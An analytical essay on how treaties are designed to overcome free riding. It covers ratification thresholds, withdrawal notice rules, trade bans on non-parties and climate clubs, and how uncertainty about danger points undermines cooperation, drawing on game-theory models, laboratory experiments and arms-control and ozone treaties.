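Suppose nineteen of twenty states have ratified and the last one refuses. The treaty cannot enter into force, but the nineteen could sign a new one among themselves and get 16.5 each instead of 0. The state that refused would then get 19, more than the 17.5 it would have had as a member. Any of the twenty governments that expects this has a reason to refuse. If states lose nothing by starting again, the same incentive to refuse exists at nineteen members, then at eighteen, and in Barrett's model it disappears only at three.

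Starting again takes time, though, because negotiators have to meet again and parliaments have to approve a new text. For each year of delay, the state that refused loses the 17.5 it would have had under the original treaty. Once the new treaty is in force, that state gains only 1.5 a year from being outside, so it needs nearly twelve years to make up for one year of delay. The threat to drop the treaty can therefore deter a patient government even if everybody knows the others will eventually go ahead without it.

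With weapons, the threat to drop the treaty if a state refuses to join may be credible even without a delay. If the refusing state's weapons would lower each restrained state's payoff by 17, the other nineteen would get −0.5 each from going ahead without it, so they would drop the treaty for their own safety. The threat is weakest against a small state whose weapons don't worry the others, but that state's refusal also matters least.

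### Groups of four with and without a fallback

Gerber and colleagues tested what people do when they know that a failed attempt can lead to a weaker agreement. They put 196 students at the University of Hamburg into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, every player had 20 tokens, and each token put into a common fund earned each of the four players 0.4 of a token. A player who expected the others to contribute nothing would keep all 20, but if all four contributed everything, each would get 32.

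Before each round, the players chose whether to join an arrangement that forced its members to contribute everything. In some groups it took effect only if all four joined. In others three were enough, and when only three joined, each member ended up with 24 while an outsider who contributed nothing ended up with 44. The remaining groups first tried to get all four to join and, if that failed, tried again with a threshold of three.

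| Rule | Rounds with all four in | Rounds with three in | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | none | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| Four first, then three | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

Lowering the requirement did not lead to more agreements. Agreements took effect in 57% of rounds when all four had to join and in 44% when three were enough, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average contributions were significantly lower when three were enough.

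The fallback seems to have reduced full membership from 57% of rounds to 35%, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Players were less willing to join at the first attempt when they knew there would be a second. The second attempt also succeeded less often than attempts in which three had been the rule from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the others learn from the first failure that somebody means to free ride, which discourages them from joining.

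The strict rule still failed in 43% of rounds, even though players lost nothing by joining when others did not. If players decided independently, a 57% success rate would mean that each joined about 87% of the time. Twenty players who each joined at that rate would all join only about 6% of the time. This extrapolation is crude because the groups were fixed and their members learned about one another, but it is a reason to be wary of applying the result to a treaty with dozens of members. The experiment also enforced the members' promises automatically, which no arms treaty can do.

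Evidence from real treaties is harder to interpret. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that these clauses make ratification easier where states are unsure whether others will cooperate. It calls them "provision-point mechanisms", after fundraising schemes in which nothing goes ahead until contributions reach a set total. Any such effect is hard to measure because few treaties lack such a clause and can serve as a comparison. Negotiators may also set a high threshold when they already expect many states to ratify. High thresholds could then coincide with quick ratification even if the clause had no effect.

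### Who chooses the number

Governments that hope to free ride may still agree to a clause that makes free riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain why in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), using a three-stage model. Countries first agree on the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they choose policies, such as how much to pollute. When they choose the number, they can foresee how it will affect the later stages.

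In equilibrium, the countries adopt a minimum that binds, and some but not all of them sign. Even countries that do not intend to sign often support the rule, possibly because it can leave them better off. In the illustration, three of the twenty states join when there is no clause, and each outsider gets 3. If the treaty requires fifteen, each outsider gets 15. A government that is sure it will stay outside therefore wants a high minimum, as long as the treaty can reach it without that government.

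In the illustration, the best number would be all twenty, because each additional member adds 17.5 to the total. A lower number could be better if restraint by twelve states already removed most of the danger.

The states in the illustration are identical. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, let them differ and find that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power can obtain a rule that lets it stay out. In the illustration, such a state would hold out for a requirement of nineteen. It would gain 1.5, and each of the others would lose 1 but still be far better off than with no treaty. In arms control, the states with the most bargaining power are often those whose weapons worry the others most, so a treaty that let them stay out might have little value.

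Harstad's *Flexible Integration* considers a group that can also compel its members to take part, with the European Union in mind. The best rule of the kind it studies sets a minimum number of participants for the policy to go ahead and a second threshold at which participation becomes mandatory for everyone. States negotiating an arms limit can adopt only the first threshold, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

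### Counts, lists and shares

Treaties mainly specify the required ratifications by a count of states, a list of named states, or a share of the activity that the treaty limits. Some combine two of these.

| Treaty | Needed for entry into force | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
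| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Mine Ban Convention | Any 40 states | December 1997 | March 1999 |

When a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, no single state can veto its entry into force, but it may start without the states that matter most. The Mine Ban Convention reached its threshold of 40 ratifications without the United States, Russia or China. This was probably acceptable because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever other countries do.

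The same problem was more serious for the Chemical Weapons Convention. When Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, in October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia, which had the largest declared stocks, had done so. The convention would now take effect after 180 days whether or not the United States joined. The United States ratified four days before that date, and Russia followed in November 1997.

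The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named states and a minimum number of others. The three had drafted much of the treaty and wanted it, so naming them carried little risk of delay. China and France, the other two recognised nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had also required their ratification, it might have taken 24 years to enter into force instead of less than two, though China or France might have joined sooner had the treaty depended on them.

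A threshold set as a share of what the treaty limits comes closest to measuring what the limit achieves, because it gives large states more weight. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states that accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption, so a state had a veto only if it accounted for more than a third. The same rule would work very differently for nuclear warheads, because a few states own nearly all of them. Russia and the United States each have more than a third, so each would have a veto.

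Requiring a certain share can also create a pivotal state that nobody planned for, and that state can ask for a lot in return for ratifying. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions, and Brumme and Rübbelke note that this took seven years. The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The remaining industrial countries had about 64%, so they could not reach 55% without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in November 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

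### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that a 1963 treaty had allowed. It cannot enter into force until all 44 countries on its list have ratified it. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the test-ban treaty is"), the list covers countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, based on data from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

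Several nuclear powers, notably Britain, China and Russia, did not want to give up testing for good while India remained free to test. India objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and because one clause made India's ratification necessary for the treaty to enter into force. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva worked by consensus. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts that negotiations there ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

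Thirty years later, the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. The ninth state, Russia, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant explains that Russia wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification.

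The other 35 named states have ratified, as have many states not on the list. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, as Persico reported in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026). Tonga's ratification brings the treaty no closer to entering into force.

Requiring all 44 listed states to ratify was always risky. If each had been 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would have been about 10%. But their decisions were not independent. Each state that has not ratified can point to another that hasn't, and as long as one refuses, the rest have little to gain by ratifying.

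The clause ought to have helped states that feared being bound before their rivals. Pakistan, for example, could ratify today knowing that the treaty would not take effect until India had ratified too. Since Pakistan has not signed, it must have another reason for refusing, such as keeping attention on India's refusal or keeping the option to test. When the United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small secret tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. The clause addresses neither objection, because the first is about whether other parties would comply after the treaty entered into force, and the second would apply even if they all did.

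The states that have ratified could still make a new treaty among themselves, as the nineteen in the illustration would. They have not, probably because it would achieve little. They mainly want restraint from the states that have not ratified. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France have ratified, and most of the other ratifiers had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

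Countries have mostly refrained from nuclear testing even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to the Korea Times. Kommersant reports that more than 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are operating. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and restraint may be fragile without it. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. IPPNW maintains that all the signatories are complying.

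### Leaving after the treaty has entered into force

An entry-into-force clause makes states pivotal only until the treaty takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. If all twenty states ratify and one later withdraws, the treaty still binds the other nineteen. The state that withdraws gets 19 instead of 17.5, so it still makes the free-riding gain that the clause was meant to remove.

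Withdrawal clauses matter as much as entry-into-force clauses for keeping a large treaty together. Most arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, but it must give notice and explain its reasons. The notice period is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Montreal Protocol is stricter about timing: a party cannot give notice until it has been bound for four years, and must then wait another year.

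Requiring notice of withdrawal gives the other members time to respond. In the three-member treaty considered earlier, a state that left could gain if the other two took a year to detect its departure and rearm. If it had to announce its departure a year ahead, and did not arm in the meantime, the others could rearm at the same time as it did and it would gain nothing. Three months' notice is much too short if the weapon takes years to build, and a state may have been preparing in secret long before it gives notice. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

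Unusually, the Mine Ban Convention bars a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires from leaving until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were at peace when they gave notice between June and August 2025, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine was at war and could not leave, so it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. All six countries border Russia, which never joined. The departures look more like a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine than a response to one another, and more than 150 other parties have stayed.

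Drafters can also make members pivotal after a treaty enters into force, by providing that it ends if too many leave. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen parties. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, any one of the five members could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, with the end of 1936 as the earliest end date. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired for everyone two years later. Japan withdrew even though this would release the American and British navies from their limits, because its government had come to regard the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio as worse than having no treaty.

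## Trade restrictions on states that stay outside

An entry-into-force clause cannot stop a state from leaving later and gaining from the restraint of those that stay. Members can try to offset that gain by refusing to trade with outsiders. An outsider then loses more trade as the treaty grows, and if the loss becomes large enough, a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game.

### How a trade ban creates a tipping number

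In Barrett's model in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), the threat of a trade ban can keep every country in the treaty, in which case no trade stops. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg derived the general conditions under which trade penalties work, including when outsiders retaliate.

In the earlier illustration with twenty states, each member's restraint adds 1 to every state's payoff and subtracts 2.5 from the member's own. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and a state loses 0.1 for each trading partner cut off. If 17 others have joined, a state that stays out gets 17 from their restraint and loses 1.7 in trade, which leaves 15.3. If it joins, it gets 18 from restraint, gives up 2.5 and loses 0.2 in trade with the two remaining outsiders, which also leaves 15.3. The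 table shows what a state gains by joining if the others' choices stay the same.

| Other states in the treaty | No ban | Ban costing 0.1 per partner | Ban costing 0.3 per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −3.4 | −7.2 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| 12 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 17 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 19 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

Without a trade ban, there is no tipping number, because joining is never better than staying outside, however many states have joined. If a ban lowers a state's payoff by 0.1 for each trading partner it loses, joining breaks even when 17 other states have joined and is better when more have. If the loss is 0.3 per partner, the tipping number is 12. In both cases, the ban makes universal restraint an equilibrium, but universal arming is also one.

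The same bans make it harder to get started. A state that joins when nine or fewer others are in loses more trading partners than it gains, so the ban makes joining less attractive than it would be without one. With ten or more others in, the ban makes joining more attractive, but not enough to make it worthwhile until membership reaches the tipping number. A harsher ban lowers the tipping number but increases the losses of the states that join first. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the tipping number is half the number of other states, plus the gain from free riding divided by twice the cost per partner. Here that is 9.5 + 7.5 = 17, and no ban of this kind could bring it below 9.5.

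Early members therefore need another reason to join, such as a large benefit from their own restraint. Alternatively, the treaty can delay both the restraint and the trade ban until enough states have ratified.

Much of the difficulty arises because the ban hurts members too. If a penalty lowered an outsider's payoff by 0.3 for each member but did not affect members' payoffs, the tipping number would be 5 instead of 12, and the first state to join would be no worse off than without the penalty.

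### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty that bans some trade with non-parties is the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, it also barred developing countries in the protocol from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. Later amendments extended the import ban to more groups of chemicals, as UNEP's current text shows.

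The drafters also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. The parties took up this proposal in 1993, according to UNEP's list of their decisions, but never adopted it.

A state could avoid the trade restrictions without joining. When the parties added new chemicals in the London Amendment of 1990, a state that did not ratify the amendment counted as a non-party for those chemicals. But according to a government note from the Global Atmosphere Division, it could keep trading if it showed that it was complying with the controls.

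The countries that made up most of the market belonged to the protocol from the start. Brazil joined in March 1990, China in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Those dates fit a tipping process, but other things besides the trade ban also changed in those years.

South Korea offers the best evidence that the trade ban worked. Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules in the 1990s, reported that the country first expanded its own CFC production, then saw what it would lose if Western markets closed to it. China and India refused to join without help paying for the switch to other chemicals, which makes them the best evidence that funding mattered. In June 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund for poorer countries, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China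 and India joined. Substitutes also mattered, because giving up CFCs costs little when a replacement is cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

The economist Ulrich Wagner tried to separate the influence of existing members from other reasons for joining by fitting a model to countries' ratification dates. Barrett and Dannenberg cite his finding that early ratifications caused others because of the trade restriction. The theory predicts this pattern, but the dates are difficult to interpret because the fund and the substitutes also arrived while membership was growing, and could have brought in several countries at about the same time.

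A reasonable guess is that the three causes worked together and that their importance varied by country. If Barrett is right that each industrial country would have wanted its own ban anyway, the early members did not need a trade threat. The trade ban could then have persuaded exporters to join, and the fund could have persuaded large countries that made and used the chemicals mostly at home. In that case, the protocol is weak evidence that trade bans could enforce a limit that the first members would not otherwise want.

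### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar idea to arms. Its annex divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the rules for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention.

| Schedule | Examples | Sales to non-parties |
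|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Prohibited |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Prohibited since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use |

The rules are strictest for the chemicals whose trade is smallest. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful uses, and even a party may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities, and parties can still export them to states outside the treaty if the recipient state certifies who will use them, for what purpose, and that nobody will pass them on.

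The clearest sign that the rules influenced a government comes from the United States. During the Senate's 1997 ratification debate, the White House's *Industry, business support CWC* cited an industry estimate that American companies stood to lose $500 million to $600 million a year in trade if the country stayed out. It described the restrictions as "designed to pressure rogue states to join". The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, suggested that the main chemical lobby might support the treaty because of the prospect of more sales to countries like Iran, but it also noted that the lobby's members would face stricter export limits if the Senate refused to ratify.

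The threat probably helped turn an influential industry into an ally, but it is unlikely to have decided the vote. American chemical exports were worth roughly $60 billion a year at the time. The government had helped negotiate the convention and wanted it for security reasons.

There is even less evidence about other states. Rautenbach and Kumar say the trade measures promoted universal membership, but they name no state that joined because of them. In April 2002, two years after the Schedule 2 ban began, 145 states had ratified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The convention now has 193 parties, so nearly fifty joined later. Many of these had little chemical industry and may have delayed because the treaty was not urgent for them. If so, the trade rules would not have hurried them much.

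Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, although nearly every possible supplier is now a party and the loss of trade is about as large as it can get. Syria, which had a large stockpile, joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten military strikes. Access to a few chemicals seems to have mattered much less than security to the states whose chemical weapons worried others most.

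### Climate clubs

A trade penalty can also cover goods unconnected with the treaty. Nordhaus (2015) proposed in *Climate Clubs* that countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from countries that refuse. He rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of goods because they would be complicated and put little pressure on outsiders. For example, coal-fired power stations produce much of America's carbon dioxide, but the country exports less than 1% of its electricity.

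Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, each combining one of four carbon prices with one of eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%. In his example for the United States, the carbon price is $25 a tonne and all the other high-income countries have joined. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4%.

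Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, tariffs of 2% or more were enough for full participation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, and with medium tariffs the global average carbon price was lower than when the club aimed for $50. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, but the harm from a given tariff does not, so a club that sets the price too high loses members and becomes less able to penalize those outside.

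Regions where cutting emissions was expensive stayed out most often. Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff, but South Africa in only 45%. This problem could be worse for an arms treaty. Suppose one of the twenty states loses 6 by restraining itself instead of 1.5, because it has more weapons or more enemies. Even if all nineteen others joined and it lost 0.3 in trade with each, it would lose only 5.7 by staying out, so it would not join.

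A large importer can gain from joining Nordhaus's club even as its only member, because a small tariff can push down the prices foreigners charge. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the sole member of a club with a 2% tariff. This depends on no other country retaliating, and he assumes that governments would first amend international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

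Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep such a promise, since fear of retaliation is what restrains tariffs. They show that if countries can retaliate, joining is never a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever other countries do). The game is then either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which more than half of the other countries must join before the rest will follow. They also point out that Nordhaus finds his stable clubs with a computer search, which does not show whether real governments would have trouble forming them.

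### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested that problem on students at two German universities. Players in groups of five chose each round whether to contribute to a common good. In the unlinked game, a player always earned 3 more by not contributing. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors also lost the gains from trading with one another. The experimenters never mentioned trade and showed players only the resulting payoffs.

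When the gains from trade were high, a player who contributed in the linked game earned 22 if all four others contributed and 2 if none did. A player who did not contribute earned 13 and 17 in the same two cases. Contributing earned more if at least three others contributed. When the gains were low, a contributor earned 14 if all four others contributed and 2 if none did, while a non-contributor earned 13 and 9. Contributing then earned more only if all four others contributed.

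Every group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on which game to play for the next five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, one vote imposed the linked game, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, the linked game needed three votes if trade gains were high and four if they were low, and those who had voted for it had to contribute. Each version had 20 groups.

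| Rule and gains from trade | Groups that chose linkage in the first vote | Groups that chose linkage in the last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Under the unilateral rule, a single player could start linkage quickly, but the attempt often failed, especially when the gains from trade were low. In 15 of 18 such failures, the group either kept failing or went back to the unlinked game. Groups under the multilateral rule were slower to try linkage but nearly always succeeded once they did. When the gains from trade were low, they earned more on average than groups under the unilateral rule.

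Supporters' commitment to contribute seems to have made the difference. In a further version, the linked game needed a majority but its supporters did not have to contribute, and it did no better than the unilateral rule. This suggests that a declaration of support for trade penalties would be much less effective than a binding treaty that takes effect only when enough states have joined.

The experiment leaves out much that would matter between governments. All five players were equally important to one another, and the experimenters guaranteed that trade would continue in the unlinked game and enforced commitments automatically. If a real club failed, it could damage trade that had been working well, which is why Nordhaus himself warns that a club would be worth the risk only if its climate benefits were clear.

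### Narrow bans and broad penalties

Members of an arms control agreement seem to have to choose between trade restrictions that are credible and ones that are severe. A ban limited to goods that help make the weapon is relatively credible, because members would not want to supply an armed outsider anyway. But the outsider will not lose much unless it depends heavily on those goods, as a state building advanced AI may depend on imported chips. A broad penalty can hurt much more, but members have less reason to keep it in place if it fails.

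Suppose nineteen of the twenty states have joined and the last one refuses whatever they do. Each member loses 0.1 or 0.3 by continuing the trade ban and gains nothing, except perhaps a warning to others. If the outsider is a large economy, the loss could be many times greater, and large economies often have large arsenals. Eichner and Pethig (2015) find the same weakness in a model of a climate embargo. In some cases the embargo would sustain a global treaty if countries believed it would be imposed, but the threat is not credible. Payments among the members can sometimes make it credible. In other cases the embargo is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

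Evasion can undo a ban. In the illustration, if smuggling and resale restored half of the lost trade, the cost of staying out would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 per partner. A state would then do better to stay out even if all nineteen others joined. The Montreal Protocol requires licences for imports and exports of the chemicals it controls, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on each party to police its own companies. In July 2024, only 68% of parties had full national rules on reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals, according to OPCW (2024). Rautenbach and Kumar add that parties' declared imports and exports have long failed to match. Most of the mismatches could be innocent, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, but they make a diversion harder to spot.

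Trade law is a bigger obstacle for broad penalties than for narrow ones. World trade rules contain exceptions for protecting health and for essential security interests, and no government has brought a formal trade case against the Montreal Protocol's restrictions. Nordhaus accepts that a uniform tariff on all goods would break existing rules, so he wants to change them. Barrett and Dannenberg think past rulings suggest that the World Trade Organization would view penalties more favorably if many countries had agreed on them than if one country imposed them alone.

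Even a lawful ban gives an outsider a reason to make the goods itself, as South Korea did at first with CFCs. If the outsider succeeds, it loses less with each trading partner that the ban cuts off, and the tipping number rises. A restriction may therefore be most effective in its first years. An outsider that expects a ban can also start making the goods before the treaty exists.

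## Uncertainty about how many participants are enough

Entry-into-force clauses and trade bans both work better if governments know how many states a limit needs. The illustrations so far assumed that they knew the number, such as six of eight states or all ten. Real governments have to estimate it. If their estimates are vague enough, a treaty can unravel even though it would have held if they had known the number, even if that number was the highest one they feared.

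### Three things governments may not know

When a limit is meant to prevent a disaster, governments may be unsure how bad the disaster would be, how much arming would trigger it (the *danger point*), and how many states must restrain themselves to stay below that point.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) mentions debris in low orbit as a problem of this kind. Beyond a critical amount of debris, each collision makes further collisions much more likely, and the orbit could become unusable. Destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons add to the debris. A government deciding whether to give up such tests cannot be sure how much harm losing the orbit would do, how much debris is too much, or how many other states would also have to stop testing.

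The number of states that must join depends partly on the danger point and partly on what outsiders do. Suppose there are ten states, and that a restrained state keeps 10 missiles while an armed one builds 60. If the danger point is a total of 300 missiles, six states must restrain themselves. If it is 200, eight must, and if it is 400, four are enough. But if the danger point is 300 and each armed state builds 100 missiles, the required number is again eight. So even if better science located the danger point, governments might still not know how many members they need.

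### One departure from a treaty of ten

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten states gains 10 if the disaster is avoided, whether or not it restrained itself, and that a state loses 2.5 by restraining itself.

If all ten states are known to be needed, the limit fails when any one of them leaves. A state would save 2.5 by leaving but lose 10, so it stays. Now suppose the required number is equally likely to be any whole number from five to ten. If one of ten members leaves, the limit fails only if the required number is ten, which has a one-in-six chance. The state would still save 2.5 by leaving but would lose only 1.7 on average, so it leaves.

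| Required number, each value equally likely | Chance that one departure from ten causes failure | Average loss to the state that leaves | Does it gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | No |
| 9 or 10 | 1/2 | 5 | No |
| 8 to 10 | 1/3 | 3.3 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 1/4 | 2.5 | Breaks even |
| 5 to 10 | 1/6 | 1.7 | Yes |

In the last case, the eighth and ninth members face the same calculation as the tenth. No state's choice changes the chance of success by more than one in six, so arming is dominant and the ten states are in a prisoner's dilemma. They end up with nothing, although each would get 7.5 if all ten joined. If scientists announced that all ten were certainly needed, which is the worst possible news about the required number, full participation would become an equilibrium again.

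Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If avoiding it is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15, the average is still 10, and a government that decides based on the average makes the same choice as before.

Not knowing the required number can even increase participation if states give up little by joining. Suppose each member gives up 1 instead of 2.5. If the states know that seven are needed, seven join and three free ride. If the number could be anything from five to ten, joining as the tenth member still raises a state's average benefit by 1.7, more than the 1 it gives up, so all ten can remain members. Similarly, the theorist Michael McBride found in 2006 that more uncertainty increases contributions when success is worth enough and reduces them when it is worth relatively little.

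### When fear of disaster holds a treaty together

In Barrett's earlier model, only three of twenty countries joined a treaty, because the rest did better outside. His 2013 paper adds a disaster that strikes every country if their combined effort falls short of a known threshold. If the loss is large compared with the cost of avoiding it, a treaty among all the countries becomes self-enforcing.

He shows why with a game that Milinski and colleagues had tried on groups of six students. Each player has €40, and unless the group pays in €120, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If all six join a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one player leaves, the other five do best to pay in a total of €84, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the leaver to pay the missing €36. The five then keep €23.20 each, but the leaver keeps only €4, so nobody leaves.

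Only half of the ten groups in the original experiment reached €120. Barrett thinks the main reason was almost surely that the players could not communicate, let alone write a treaty. But his own solution requires the five to hold back on purpose and trust the sixth to make up the difference, which would be frightening to try with weapons.

An unknown danger point removes most of this pressure. When the danger point is known, a slightly smaller effort brings on the whole disaster, but when it could lie anywhere in a wide range, the same reduction makes disaster only slightly more likely. Barrett finds that countries that don't know the danger point may want to do more together, to be safe against the worst case, yet do less than they would if they knew it. He suggests, not seriously, that a doomsday machine set to cause a catastrophe at a specified level of pollution would solve the problem.

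### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, work out exactly where cooperation should break down. Their model has N identical countries, which can cut emissions in a cheap way or an expensive way. The cheap way has a limited capacity, and even if every country used all of it, they would not get past the lowest possible danger point. Avoiding disaster therefore depends on the expensive cuts. Full effort by everyone is an equilibrium if

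X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

Here X is what each country loses if the disaster happens, and cB is the cost of one more unit of expensive cuts. Each unit made by any country also gives every country a small benefit b by slowing gradual climate change. Qmin and Qmax are the smallest and largest total cuts that might be needed, and every value between them is equally likely.

The condition comes from comparing what a country saves and risks by cutting one unit less. It saves cB but gives up b, for a net saving of cB − b. It also raises the chance of disaster by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), for an expected loss of X/(Qmax − Qmin). If the net saving is larger, every country trims its effort, and the only equilibrium is for none of them to do anything. Full effort can hold only if the range Qmax − Qmin is no wider than X/(cB − b). In the table for ten states, the same calculation gives 10/2.5 = 4, so leaving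 breaks even when the required number has four possible values.

In a numerical example from Barrett's 2013 paper, wide uncertainty about the cuts needed to avert disaster makes cooperation much harder to sustain, but slight uncertainty does not. The example has 20 countries, and each further unit of cuts costs a country more than the last. If they know that they need 600 units in total, a loss from disaster of about 421 each is enough to sustain cooperation. If they might need anything from 590 to 610, Barrett's table gives a minimum loss of 8,703, which looks too high. By his own payoff formula, a country doing its share of 610 units saves about 29.5 by doing one unit less and raises the chance of disaster by one in twenty, so a loss of 590 should be enough. For a range from 500 to 700, the same calculation gives 6,800.

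### Known and unknown danger points in the laboratory

The first test, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012), used 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player received ten poker chips that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost about €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a group target and announced a personal pledge, neither of which was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate.

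In half of the groups, the players knew that they needed 150 chips. The obvious solution was for each player to give 15, and a player who gave nothing instead would save €5.25 but cause the loss. In the other half, the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200 and was set by spinning a wheel after the players had chosen. The experimenters also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20.

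Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was unknown, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

Players who did not know the number pledged slightly more on average than those who did, but contributed only about half as much. Many had used their announcements to encourage others. Some proposed less than the 200 chips that would have been best for the group, because they thought a lower target would be more believable.

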